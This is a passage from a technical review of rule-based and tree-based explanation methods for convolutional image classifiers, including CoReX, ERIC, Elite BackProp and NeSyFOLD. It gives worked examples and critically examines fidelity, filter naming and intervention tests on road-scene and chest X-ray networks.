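The special training lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons in which a network had to recognise a single category. For VGG-16 and birds, accuracy fell from 98.91% to 96.51%, so errors more than tripled. When VGG-16 had to tell six animals apart, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60%. But the special networks have an extra convolutional layer, and no ordinary network in the comparison has one, so the gain may have nothing to do with parts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that the special networks were usually less robust to adversarial attacks.

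Like the rules that González and colleagues extracted from retrained networks, the tree explains a modified network rather than the one a user would otherwise have trained.

The method also excludes residual networks such as ResNet-50, because their skip connections, which carry activations past some layers, mix the patterns of different filters. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) removed this restriction. It trains groups of filters so that their maps are strongly correlated within a group and dissimilar between groups. A group can represent a region without a fixed shape, such as the sky, whereas the earlier filters could represent only roughly ball-shaped areas. This method changes the network's weights too.

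### A linear account of one prediction

The layers above the top filters compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. For a given image, it is fixed which results become zero. Near that image, the score *y* is therefore a linear function of the activations *x*:

*y* = (sum of *g* × *x* over all filters and positions) + *b*.

Each weight *g* measures how quickly the score changes with that activation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues then combine the positions, leaving one strength and one weight per filter. The product of the two is the filter's contribution to the score.

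The linear account holds only near the image. For example, if a score equals *head* + max(0, *wing* − 4), an image with a head activation of 5 and a wing activation of 6 scores 7. Near this image, the wing has a weight of 1, so the linear account gives it a contribution of 6. But removing the wing lowers the score only from 7 to 5, because the first four units of wing activation add nothing to the score.

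### Merging accounts into decision modes

The tree for a category begins with a root connected directly to one leaf for each training image of that category. Each leaf holds its image's weights. The algorithm then repeatedly merges two of the root's children under a new node, which the researchers call a decision mode. The mode's weights match the direction of the weights of all the images below it as closely as possible, and a penalty on the number of filters removes filters that matter little.

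Merging makes the explanation more general but can make the tree worse at separating the category from other images. The algorithm measures this separation by the total log-likelihood of the category's images, then subtracts 1 for every mode directly below the root to get the tree's score. A merge removes one such mode, so it raises the score if it lowers the log-likelihood by less than 1. The algorithm stops when no merge raises the score.

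The example below uses a photograph of a standing bird and three filters that people have labelled head, feet and wing. Its numbers are invented.

| | Head | Feet | Wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in this photograph | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights for this photograph | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weights of mode A (mostly standing birds) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Weights of mode B (mostly flying birds) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

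The photograph's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with mode A and 0.50 with mode B, so the photograph goes to A. In mode A, the head contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the feet 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, or 67% and 33% of the total. The photograph keeps moving down the tree, each time to the child with the most similar weights. The first child might be a mode for one species in one pose. The photograph's own weights, which a leaf would hold, give 58% for the head, 39% for the feet and 3% for the wing. Mode A is more general and easier to read because it leaves out the wing.

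### Results at different depths

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the trees on AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They used six animals from PASCAL-Part, 30 from an ImageNet collection, and about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, which they treated as a single category. Each network had to distinguish one category from random images. The table gives the results for VGG-16 and birds, where the network itself was 96.5% accurate.

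| Level of the tree | Modes at that level | Accuracy | Prediction error | Fit of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 91.5% | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 32 | 92.2% | 0.099 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 64 | 88.3% | 0.101 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 230 | 88.6% | 0.087 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 430 | 88.9% | 0.083 | 0.37 |
| Leaves | One per bird image | 85.3% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Prediction error is the average difference between the tree's score and the network's, as a share of the range of scores. Fit, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the filter contributions in the tree overlap with those in the image's own linear account.

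The five modes that a person could read have a fit of only 0.21. The other three networks had better fits at this level, between 0.33 and 0.47, but even their general modes lose more than half of the detail. The leaves are perfect on both measures because each one copies the account it is compared with, but a separate account for every photograph does not summarize the network. Accuracy is still lowest at the leaves. The researchers say this is because the method looks for what images of the category have in common and ignores other images.

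The paper does not report fidelity, but accuracies of 96.5% and 91.5% on the same images mean that fidelity at the second level must be between 88% and 95%. The tree for VGG-M was more accurate on birds than the network itself (97.2% against 96.0%), so it did not reproduce all of the network's mistakes.

In one test, the researchers intervened in the network by removing the activations of all filters assigned to a part, then compared the fall in the score with the tree's estimate. For birds, the average error was 1.3% of the score at the second level and 0.9% at the hundredth. This is stronger evidence than the fit, which compares the tree only with another linear account. But the error formula averages signed differences, so overestimates on some images can cancel underestimates on others.

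#### Where the part names come from

People supply the names of the parts after training. For the bird photographs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues assigned every filter to the nearest of four landmarks: breast, forehead, nape or tail. Even a filter that responds to the feet, or to the branch under the bird, gets one of these names. The tree would then attribute the prediction to, say, the tail when the network was using the background. Covering the branch in the photograph would reveal this, but the removal test would not, because it removes the same filters whatever their names.

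Networks do respond to surroundings in this way. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), which uses a language model to name a network's concepts, one concept found in a photograph of an American chameleon corresponded to the leaves and stems around the animal. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses logical expressions, learned from positive and negative examples, to describe what activates a hidden unit. These descriptions can include more than parts of the object.

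### Rules about how parts are arranged

The tree adds up each filter's activations over all positions. If a bird's head and feet changed places and the filters responded equally strongly, a given mode would assign them the same contributions as before. This is a problem for categories that differ only in how their parts are arranged. The Picasso data set, for example, contains artificial faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their natural places or swapped around. Both classes have the same parts, so no rule about which parts are present can separate them, but a rule such as "the eyes are above the mouth" might.

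Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, introduced CoReX to find rules of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Start from the score for a class and divide it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each one contributed, then repeat this down to the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and two inputs that contributed 6 and 2, they receive 7.5 and 2.5.
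2. Do this separately for each filter in the last convolutional layer, to find where in the image its "concept" counted for or against the class. Discard filters whose relevance is below a threshold.
3. Draw a polygon around each remaining region and record how the polygons are related: left or right, above or below, close together, overlapping, or one inside another.
4. Give these facts to Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Aleph takes an image that the network assigned to the class, writes the most specific rule that covers it, and looks for a more general rule by dropping conditions. It then sets aside the images that the rule covers and repeats the process with the rest.

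One resulting rule, with names supplied by people, is

if the spout is right of the handle, then teapot.

Both concepts must also count in favour of the class. A concept that counts against the class is still present in the image, whereas in a negated condition, covered in the next section, it is absent. The rule covers only teapots that point to the right, as Finzel and colleagues acknowledge, so other teapots need their own rules.

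CoReX does not need a network specially trained to recognize object parts. The researchers used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with filters already trained on photographs and retrained only the last layers, as many users would.

#### Fidelity and masking

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on the Picasso faces, on photographs labelled female or male, on teapots and vases, and on small images of colon tissue. They also masked filters in the networks by setting them to zero, first only those below the relevance threshold and then also those named in the rules. The last two columns give the networks' F1 scores.

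| Images | Fidelity of the rules | Irrelevant filters masked | Rule filters masked as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces, training | 98.6% | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso faces, test | 99.8% | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Female or male, test | 99.8% | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training | 99.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colon tissue, test | 99.8% | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The test fidelity figures are high, but Aleph learned a new set of rules from the test images, which the network had not seen, and the researchers measured fidelity on those same images. Aleph can also add an image to its theory as a special case if no general rule covers it. On the Picasso training faces, the three broadest rules covered only 44, 43 and 40 of the 257 images the network accepted. Popper, another rule learner, reached 84.6% to 89.0% fidelity on the Picasso faces and close to 100% on most of the other data.

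The effect of masking depends heavily on the task. For Picasso faces, the network needs some of the 44 filters in the training rules, but masking 44 other relevant filters might have done similar damage, which Finzel and colleagues did not test. For teapots, the network's performance remained perfect without the ten filters in the rules. The network therefore did not need the concepts in those rules, even though the rules gave almost the same answers as the network.

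#### Whether the network uses the relation

The experiments mask concepts in the network but never relations. A network might separate the Picasso faces without comparing two parts, since its dense layers receive activations from every position and could learn that the mouth filter should be active near the bottom. The rule "the eyes are above the mouth" would fit its answers equally well. Convolutional networks also may not learn relations easily. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that earlier studies concluded these networks could hardly learn whether two shapes are the same in a way that carries over to new shapes.

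Aleph also searches a very large number of relations. The tissue rules draw on 670 relevant filters, which form about 448,000 ordered pairs, each with more than 20 possible relations. Because Aleph learns the rules from only 496 images, some relations will match the network's answers by chance. The broadest of these rules is "cancerous, if concept 1097 is bottom right of concept 247", which covers 213 of the 250 cancerous images. Rotating a slide doesn't change the diagnosis, so "bottom right" is unlikely to have a medical meaning. In the photographs of people, the largest group that the network classified as female satisfied "eyes above smiling mouth". Almost every upright face has its eyes above its mouth, so the informative part of this rule is the smile.

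Mirroring the photographs would test the teapot rule directly. The spout would move to the other side of the handle, so any answer that depends on their order would change unless another rule applied. If the network's answers stayed the same where the rule set's changed, the network would not be basing them on that order.

The researchers instead asked four people with experience of birds to rank explanations for a classifier of similar species. The raters preferred heat maps combined with verbal rules to either alone. But they also ranked official species descriptions highly, even though these contain no information about the network, so the ranking measures how helpful an explanation seems, not whether it is true. The raters agreed moderately about sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all about blackbirds (0.18).

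One rule for faces included an artefact at the border of the image. When Finzel and colleagues excluded the artefact, Aleph found new rules that covered all the previous images except the one containing it. Two different sets of rules thus matched the network almost equally well. The correction changed only the surrogate, so the network could still use the border.

*HyDI* (2026) avoids this gap by making learned rules part of the classifier. When a rule predicts a class, the prediction bypasses the neural network. The rule is therefore the actual reason for that prediction, and correcting the rule corrects the classifier.

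## Rules over filter activations, from road scenes to chest X-rays

CoReX builds its rules from where a network's filters respond and how those regions are arranged. ERIC (Townsend et al., 2020) records only whether each filter is active in the image. A typical ERIC rule is "if the crowd filter is active and the grass filter is not, then street". Reducing each filter to active or inactive keeps the rules simple but discards most of the information in the activations.

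### Turning a filter into a literal

ERIC adds up the absolute values in a filter's map of activations (after pooling, if a pooling step follows the layer), so that each image has one number per filter. The filter's threshold is the average of this number over all training images. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the filter's activation at position *j* of image *i*, and there are *n* training images, then

*a*ᵢ = |*A*ᵢ₁| + |*A*ᵢ₂| + …

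θ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*

and the filter counts as active in image *i* if *a*ᵢ > θ. The invented example below has four training images and a map with four positions. The sums add up to 40, so the threshold is 10.

| Image | Activations | Sum | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 9, 0, 0 | 9 | No |
| B | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 12 | Yes |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| D | 0, 0, 18, 0 | 18 | Yes |

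Suppose the filter detects cars. Image A has a clear peak, perhaps from one small car, but ERIC treats it like image C, where the filter hardly responds. Image B has only weak activations spread over the whole map, yet ERIC counts the filter as active there, as it does in image D. The result for one image also depends on the other images in the training set. Without image D, the threshold would be 7.3 and the filter would count as active in image A.

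Binarisation in this form removes both the strength and position of a response. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, each with 49 positions after pooling at the usual image size. ERIC therefore reduces 25,088 activations to 512 true-or-false values.

Losing the strength of responses may matter less than losing their position. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) describes a binarisation that sets each response separately to 1 if it is above zero and to 0 otherwise. This preserves where each filter responded. Linear classifiers did almost as well with these values as with the original ones. But a linear classifier can use thousands of values, while a short rule uses only a few, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of position.

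In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace the lower accuracy of extracted rules to binarising the filters after training. This is plausible because ordinary training does not encourage filters to be clearly on or off. Binarising has a similar effect in language models. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), binarised features were easier to interpret on average, but putting them into the model made its predictions worse. The gain in interpretability also disappeared when the average gave more weight to frequently active features.

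### From literals to rules

ERIC then works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record, for each image, which filters are active and which class the network chooses.
2. Grow a decision tree that predicts the network's choice from the filters. At each branch, test the filter that best separates the classes, as measured by the Gini index (the probability that two randomly drawn images have different classes).
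3. Stop at a maximum depth, or when a branch would receive less than 1% of the images at the node above it.
4. Turn each path through the tree into a rule that concludes with the most common class at the end of the path.
5. Merge rules where possible. For example, "if A and B, then street" and "if A and not B, then street" become "if A, then street".

The tree is trained on the network's predictions rather than the true labels, so the goal is fidelity to the network. The literals are at first only codes, such as LW and SG. To name a filter, people look at the ten training images with the highest summed activations for it and decide what they have in common.

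### Five kinds of road scene

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on photographs of desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. They trained a VGG16 network from scratch on each of the ten possible combinations of three classes, and extracted rules from each of the last six convolutional layers with tree depths from one to five. The last layer and a depth of five gave the best accuracy on validation images. The table shows results for half of the combinations at this setting.

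| Classes | Network's test accuracy | Rules' test accuracy | Rules | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 83.0% | 81.0% | 31 | 167 |
| Forest, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 34 | 185 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |

The rules for desert, forest and street use only 33 variables, although the layer has 512 filters. There are 25 rules with about five conditions each, so a patient reader could read them all.

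For driveway, forest and street, accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points. The rules must therefore disagree with the network on at least 21.3% of the test images, which makes them a poor explanation. A tree of this depth could not reproduce the network's answers from the binarised filters. This was not a failure to generalise, because the rules did nearly as badly on the images used to extract them (73.4%, compared with the network's 97.9%).

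The accuracy loss of only 0.1 points for desert, forest and highway is also less impressive than it looks. On the training images, the network was 95.0% accurate and the rules 85.0%, so they disagreed on at least a tenth of those images. The gap shrank on the test images mainly because the network did much worse there.

According to the paper's abstract, the accuracy of the rules correlates with that of the network. The evidence for this is based on the rules' accuracy averaged over all layers and depths. At the best setting, a more accurate network did not reliably produce more accurate rules. The correlation across the ten pairs of test accuracies is only 0.16, and it falls to −0.40 without the desert, forest and street combination.

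#### Depth and layers

Deeper trees were more accurate and more faithful to the network, but they also produced more conditions. Townsend and colleagues only tried depths up to five, so still deeper trees might have done better but been harder to read.

Rules from later layers were generally better too. This makes sense because ERIC bypasses everything after the layer it binarises, so extracting rules from an early layer discards more of the network's computation. The tenth layer did unusually well for its position. Like the thirteenth layer, which is the last, it is followed by pooling, and Townsend and colleagues suggest that pooling before binarisation may help.

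ERIC can also extract rules from several layers at once. One set of rules predicts the network's answer from the last layer, another uses the layer before to predict when each filter in the last layer is active, and so on. Townsend and colleagues added layers one at a time, back to the eighth. As they did, accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially, even though they made the trees stop branching sooner.

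For example, if each of the 33 variables in the rules for desert, forest and street needed another 25 rules to explain it, one additional layer would add 825 rules. These would refer to filters that need their own explanations. ERIC does not substitute the rules into each other as DeepRED does, which slows the growth but does not stop it.

### Crowds, grass and missing trees

Rule 1 for desert, forest and street has two conditions:

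if crowd and not grass, then street.

The rule can accurately describe how the network's answers relate to its filters because the network had to choose between only three scenes, and in its training photographs crowds were much less likely on desert or forest roads than on streets. It is wrong as a general statement about the world, since a crowd on a beach or in a railway station would also satisfy it. If the researchers added a class such as beaches, the rule would have to change even if the filters stayed the same.

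Rule 17 depends mostly on what is missing:

if grass and not tree trunks and not treetops and not other trees, then desert.

Grass without trees could equally be a meadow, but the network had no such class. The negated conditions make the rule informative, because without them it would fit any forest road with a grassy verge. (The paper's rule 7 is best left aside. It concludes "street" in the table of rules but "forest" in the text.)

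A negated condition means only that the filter's total activation was no higher than its average, not that the object is absent. In one test photograph, the network and rule 17 both classified a forest road with only a few trees as a desert road. Townsend and colleagues suggest that there were too few trees to activate the tree filters. A reader who took "not treetops" literally would think that the network had overlooked the trees, when the filter may have responded to them below the threshold. In another photograph, the network and rule 1 both classified a forest road as a street because it had people on it and no grass. These examples show how a rule can help explain a mistake, but three hand-picked photographs cannot show how often it does.

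#### What the names rest on

The filter names are the weakest part of these rules. Ten similar images may share many features, and looking at them does not reveal which feature the filter responds to. The images used to name the "crowd" filter all show streets, so it might respond to shopfronts or street lamps. The "grass" filter mostly responded to desert scenes with patches of grass, so it could also be detecting sand. One filter's top images included cars, a lake and planks of wood, and the researchers called it "other trees" because they had no better name.

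*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) names units with a test like NeuroLogic's, but blurs the part of the image where the unit seems to respond and enlarges the blurred area until the unit switches off. People still choose the name, but they can look at a region the unit needed rather than at whole photographs. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the unit might instead switch off because blurring makes the image unfamiliar.

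They also tested whether these explanations help people predict a network's answers. After studying example images with explanations, participants predicted how the network would classify new images. For huskies and wolves, they were right 85% of the time on average, compared with 68% for people who had seen no explanations. For two species of fox, the explanations did not help. The study had 465 participants across all conditions. This test is more informative than the preference ranking that Finzel and colleagues used for CoReX.

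### Rules for fluid around the lungs

In *From explanation to intervention* (2024), Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, including Townsend, applied ERIC to a VGG16 network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained the network on 400 chest X-rays, half of them healthy, and kept another 80 for validation. The training method they used associates each class with a few filters that respond rarely but strongly. This makes the filters easier to interpret, but it also means that the rules describe a specially trained network.

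Ngan and colleagues extracted rules from the last convolutional layer, with at most three conditions per rule. To name the filters, they trained a separate network to find nine anatomical regions in an X-ray, such as the collarbones and the outline of the heart. They named a filter after a region if the filter's active area overlapped that region sufficiently in more than 70% of the training images. Only 19% of the filters matched a region, and they called the other 81% uninterpretable.

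A region's name shows where a filter responds but not what it responds to. The researchers therefore compared each filter's activations with measurements of texture in its region. One heart filter was more active when the region looked uniform, as it does when fluid hides the edge of the heart. A filter for the upper mediastinum (the upper part of the space between the lungs) was more active when the region had visible structure, so "not upper mediastinum" means that this region looks hazy, which can be a sign of disease. In the road scenes, a negated condition instead suggested that something was absent.

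#### What the clinicians could change

Ngan and colleagues built an interface that shows the rules as a tree, with the anatomical region for each filter. Clinicians can select a patient and see the X-ray with the region marked. They can also try replacing a filter in the tree with another and see the new tree and its results.

The original rules used five filters. An experienced medical professional found no meaningful connection between pleural effusion and three of them, two on the right collarbone and one without a region. The researchers replaced these three with filters for the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter each lung. Some of the revised rules were:

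- if upper mediastinum and not heart, then healthy;
- if not upper mediastinum and not left hilum, then effusion;
- if not upper mediastinum and left hilum but not right hilum, then effusion.

They also tried a different heart filter and a rule set made only from filters that rarely matched any region. Sensitivity is the share of effusion cases a model detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it recognises as healthy.

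| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – |
| Original rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Revised rules | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Revised rules, other heart filter | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Rules from uninterpretable filters | 48.5% | 64.0% | Not given |

The revision barely reduced accuracy. However, these figures appear to come from the 400 training images. Every sensitivity and specificity in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which fits 200 training images per class. With the 40 validation images per class, a sensitivity of 93.0% would correspond to 37.2 images, which is impossible. The table therefore does not show how well the rules match the network's decisions on new patients.

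If there were 400 images, the network made 15 errors and the original rules made 22. They disagreed on seven images, so the network must have been right on all seven. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a simple model of medical insurance costs closely matched a network's predictions but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

The medical case for the new filters is also weaker than the researchers suggest when they call the revised rules "clinically relevant". Pleural effusion usually shows in the lower part of the lungs, but none of the four filters corresponds to the costophrenic angles, the lower outer corners where fluid often collects. Two of the sources cited in support of the revised rules are a report of one case and a report of six cases of effusion in sarcoidosis, a disease that can enlarge the lymph nodes at the hilum. These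 reports show that effusion can be connected to the hilum, but not that the hilum is a good general sign of effusion.

### Changing the rules and changing the network

Editing the rules does not change the network, just as it did not when Finzel and colleagues excluded the border artefact from CoReX's rules. The X-ray network could still use the collarbone filters. The edit would affect a hospital's decisions only if the hospital classified X-rays with the revised rules instead of the network. Otherwise, it would only replace one explanation with another that doctors found more acceptable.

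The three anatomical rule sets use different filters, but all agree with the network on 96.8% to 98.2% of the images, so high fidelity cannot establish which filters the network depends on. The tree selects filters that predict the network's answer, and a filter can do that without contributing to that answer.

Suppose a network detects effusion using only filter 1, and filter 2 happens to be active in exactly the same images as filter 1. The rule "if filter 2 is active, then effusion" has a fidelity of 100%. If we mute filter 2 by setting its output to zero, the network's answers stay the same, but the rule predicts "healthy" for every patient. Measuring fidelity on ordinary images could not have revealed this mistake, because in those images filter 2 is active whenever filter 1 is, and only then.

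Intervention is therefore a harder test than fidelity. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules behind models that make predictions from tables, requires both. A rule must match the model's outputs and accuracy and pass an intervention on the model's internal parts. The intervention is meant to exclude rules that closely match the unmodified model but depend on parts they do not mention.

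#### Muting filters in the X-ray network

Ngan and colleagues also intervened in the network itself. They muted groups of filters, left the others working and measured the network's accuracy.

| Filters left working | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 96.2% |
| All filters with an anatomical region | 94.3% |
| All uninterpretable filters | 93.0% |
| Filters for the four regions in the revised rules | 92.0% |
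| Filters for the collarbones and costophrenic angles | 54.8% |

The fourth row supports the revised rules. The network kept most of its accuracy with only the filters for the heart, upper mediastinum and both hila, so these regions contain nearly enough information for its decisions. The result for the collarbones and costophrenic angles is close to guessing. This supports the decision to drop the collarbone filters, but it also suggests the network makes little use of the costophrenic angles, where doctors would look for fluid. However, the labelling network had difficulty with these angles, so it may have missed some filters that respond to them.

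The uninterpretable filters are the main problem for the rules. The network was 93.0% accurate using only these filters, but a rule set made from a few of them was hardly better than guessing. They evidently contain a great deal of information, spread over so many filters that a rule with three conditions cannot capture it. Ngan and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the muting results, although they also suggest that such filters may have learned nothing relevant and could be disregarded.

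Relative to their number, the filters with regions were still more informative than the uninterpretable ones. Random groups of uninterpretable filters, the same size as the groups with regions, never exceeded about 78%. The network had equally many muted filters in both cases, so the results are less likely to reflect only damage from muting.

Keeping only some filters active tests whether they are sufficient, but not whether the network needs them. Ngan and colleagues came closer to testing whether it does by muting one region together with all the uninterpretable filters. For each of the four regions in the revised rules, accuracy fell at least 4.5 points below that of the full network. Muting the uninterpretable filters alone lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, so muting the region accounts for at least 2.6 more.

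Filters can be necessary for accurate predictions without being sufficient. *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022), an earlier study of the same disease, grouped filters by the parts of the X-ray where they were most active. Muting the filters for the mediastinum and for the angles between the heart and diaphragm reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but those two groups alone were not enough for accurate predictions. Muting a single filter can also fail to reveal that the network relies on it, because another filter may take over. The networks in that study kept their accuracy with 60% to 70% of their filters muted at random.

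None of these experiments directly tests the revised rules. The researchers muted whole groups of filters rather than the four named in the rules, and they measured accuracy rather than agreement. A direct test would mute one of the four, apply the rules and the network to the same altered activations, and check whether their predictions changed for the same patients.

#### A rule about greyness

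The 2022 study also applied ERIC to COVID-19 diagnosis from chest X-rays. The healthy and COVID-19 X-rays came from different collections, which makes the kind of shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues found more likely. The extracted rules averaged 99.7% fidelity over five networks. One rule was "if not MC and NY and not ET, then COVID-19". A plot of MC's activations showed that this filter responded to how grey the whole image was, which has no medical meaning.

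Reading the rule exposed a possible shortcut that neither accuracy nor fidelity would have revealed. But MC belonged to a group of filters without a clear anatomical region, and Ngan and colleagues found that muting the whole group hardly affected the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. Those networks therefore did not need MC to classify these images, though they could still have used greyness through other filters, since many respond to overall brightness or contrast. The researchers could test this by adjusting only the greyness of healthy X-rays to match the COVID-19 collection and checking whether the network's answers changed.

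## Replacing the last layers with a logic program

A doctor's edits to ERIC's rules don't change how the network classifies X-rays, because the rules only describe the network. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) instead uses rules to classify images. It keeps a trained network up to its last convolutional layer and replaces the later layers with a logic program that determines the class from the active filters.

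### Default rules with exceptions

NeSyFOLD reduces each filter to active or inactive, as ERIC does, but measures the response differently. It squares the filter's activations, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives a number called the norm. The threshold for each filter is

θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

of its norms over the training images. Squaring favours a strong response in one place over weak responses everywhere. In the ERIC example, the single peak in image A (0, 9, 0, 0) had a lower sum than the weak activations in image B (4, 3, 3, 2). Its norm is higher, at 9 compared with 6.2. The threshold works out at about 9.4, so image A still just misses it, and the filter counts as active only in image D.

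Next, the FOLD-SE-M algorithm learns rules from a table in which each row shows which filters are active for one image and the image's class. These are default rules, which state what is usually true and then list exceptions. The textbook example is "if X is a bird and not a penguin, then X flies".

Suppose it has 100 bedrooms and 200 other rooms (the numbers are invented). It looks for literals that cover many bedrooms and few other rooms. "Bed" covers 90 bedrooms and 20 other rooms. The ratio of wrong to right images is 0.22, well below the limit of 0.8 that Padalkar and colleagues set, so the literal is acceptable. FOLD-SE-M then swaps the roles. It treats the 20 wrongly covered rooms as the images to cover and the 90 bedrooms as the images to avoid. If "sink" covers 18 of the 20 and only one of the 90, the result is

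if bed and not exception 1, then bedroom;

if sink, then exception 1.

Together, these rules cover 89 bedrooms and two other rooms. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, as in *FOLD-RM* (2022), an earlier algorithm from the same family. Another setting prevents rules that cover very few images.

The finished rule set is a stratified answer set program. In such a program, "not sink" is true if the program cannot derive "sink". Stratified means that no condition depends on its own negation, even indirectly. The rules "A if not B" and "B if not A" together break this requirement and have two solutions, one in which A is true and one in which B is true. A stratified program always has exactly one solution, so it gives a definite answer for each image.

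### Tracing one prediction

Consider the rule "if bed and pillow and not sink, then bedroom", and a photograph with these invented values:

| Filter | Norm | Threshold | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 14.2 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Pillow | 7.1 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Sink | 3.0 | 8.0 | No |

The program receives two facts, "bed" and "pillow". No fact or rule establishes "sink", so "not sink" is true. All three conditions therefore hold, and the answer is "bedroom". A separate program, s(CASP), can print these conditions as a justification.

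The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the class. If the photograph showed a hotel room with a washbasin and the sink filter had a norm of 9, this rule would fail even though the bed filter was far above its threshold, and the program would try the next rule.

### Labels from segmented images

The learned rules at first refer to filters by number. Townsend and colleagues named ERIC's filters by looking at photographs, but Padalkar and colleagues automated this step with ADE20k, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. For each filter in the rules, the algorithm takes the ten photographs with the highest norms. It enlarges the filter's map to the size of each photograph to find the highlighted region, and calculates what share of that region each object occupies. It then combines the shares from the ten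 photographs into a score for each object. The filter's label includes every object whose score is within a set margin of the best. For example, if cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets1_door1". The numbers in the label distinguish this filter from others labelled with the same objects.

Padalkar and colleagues call the score "intersection over union", but their formula divides by the highlighted region alone, which favours large surfaces. Suppose a filter highlights 100 pixels, of which 40 cover an entire small mirror and 60 cover part of the 10,000-pixel wall around it. Their formula gives 0.4 for the mirror and 0.6 for the wall. A true intersection over union also includes the parts of the object outside the highlighted region in the denominator. It gives 0.4 for the mirror and 60 / 10,040 ≈ 0.006 for the wall, so the filter would be named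 after the mirror, which is more plausible.

To test the labels, the researchers looked at test images that the rules had classified correctly and checked whether an object in the label was visible in the highlighted region. A label passed if any one of its objects was visible, so labels with more objects did better. The check also can't show that a filter responds to the object it is named after, since a highlighted region containing a mirror would also show the wall around it.

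### Training for fewer active filters

Rules are shorter when each class depends on only a few filters. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, introduced the training method that Ngan and colleagues later used for their X-ray network. During training, it keeps a running total of each filter's activation on each class. The *K* filters with the highest totals become the elite of that class, and any other filter incurs a penalty when it responds to the class:

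penalty = (filter's total / total of the *K*th filter) × activation.

If the *K*th filter has a total of 100, the penalty multiplies the activation of a filter with a total of 90 by 0.9, and that of a filter with a total of 10 by 0.1. The penalty is therefore heaviest for filters that narrowly missed the top *K*, which widens the gap between the top *K* and the rest.

Kasioumis and colleagues tested this with decision trees on photographs of forest roads, highways and streets. Compared with ordinary training, elite training reduced the number of different filters the trees used from 44 to 12 and raised their fidelity from 82.4% to 89.9%. The network was also slightly more accurate (89.5% compared with 87.5%). On six kinds of animal, the number of filters fell from 54 to 26 and fidelity rose from 57.7% to 72.7%, which is still low.

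### Results against ERIC

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of scenes and German traffic signs, using a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet. Each group of three numbers in the table gives the rules' accuracy, fidelity and rule-set size. The NeSyFOLD results are averages over five runs.

| Images | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, elite training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
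| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 92%, 93%, 28 | 92%, 93%, 12 |
| The same and kitchen | 94% | 81%, 82%, 118 | 84%, 85%, 49 | 86%, 87%, 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 90%, –, 127 | 92%, 94%, 26 | 91%, 92%, 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 75%, –, 176 | 79%, 83%, 60 | 78%, 82%, 23 |
| Five indoor scenes | 85% | 63%, 65%, 171 | 64%, 67%, 131 | 67%, 70%, 30 |
| Ten indoor scenes | 70% | 36%, 39%, 208 | 42%, 46%, 131 | 44%, 49%, 65 |
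| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

NeSyFOLD was more accurate than ERIC on every data set and had smaller rule sets, averaging 120 conditions compared with ERIC's 211. Elite training reduced the average to 36. The rule set for three kinds of road had seven conditions, few enough to read easily.

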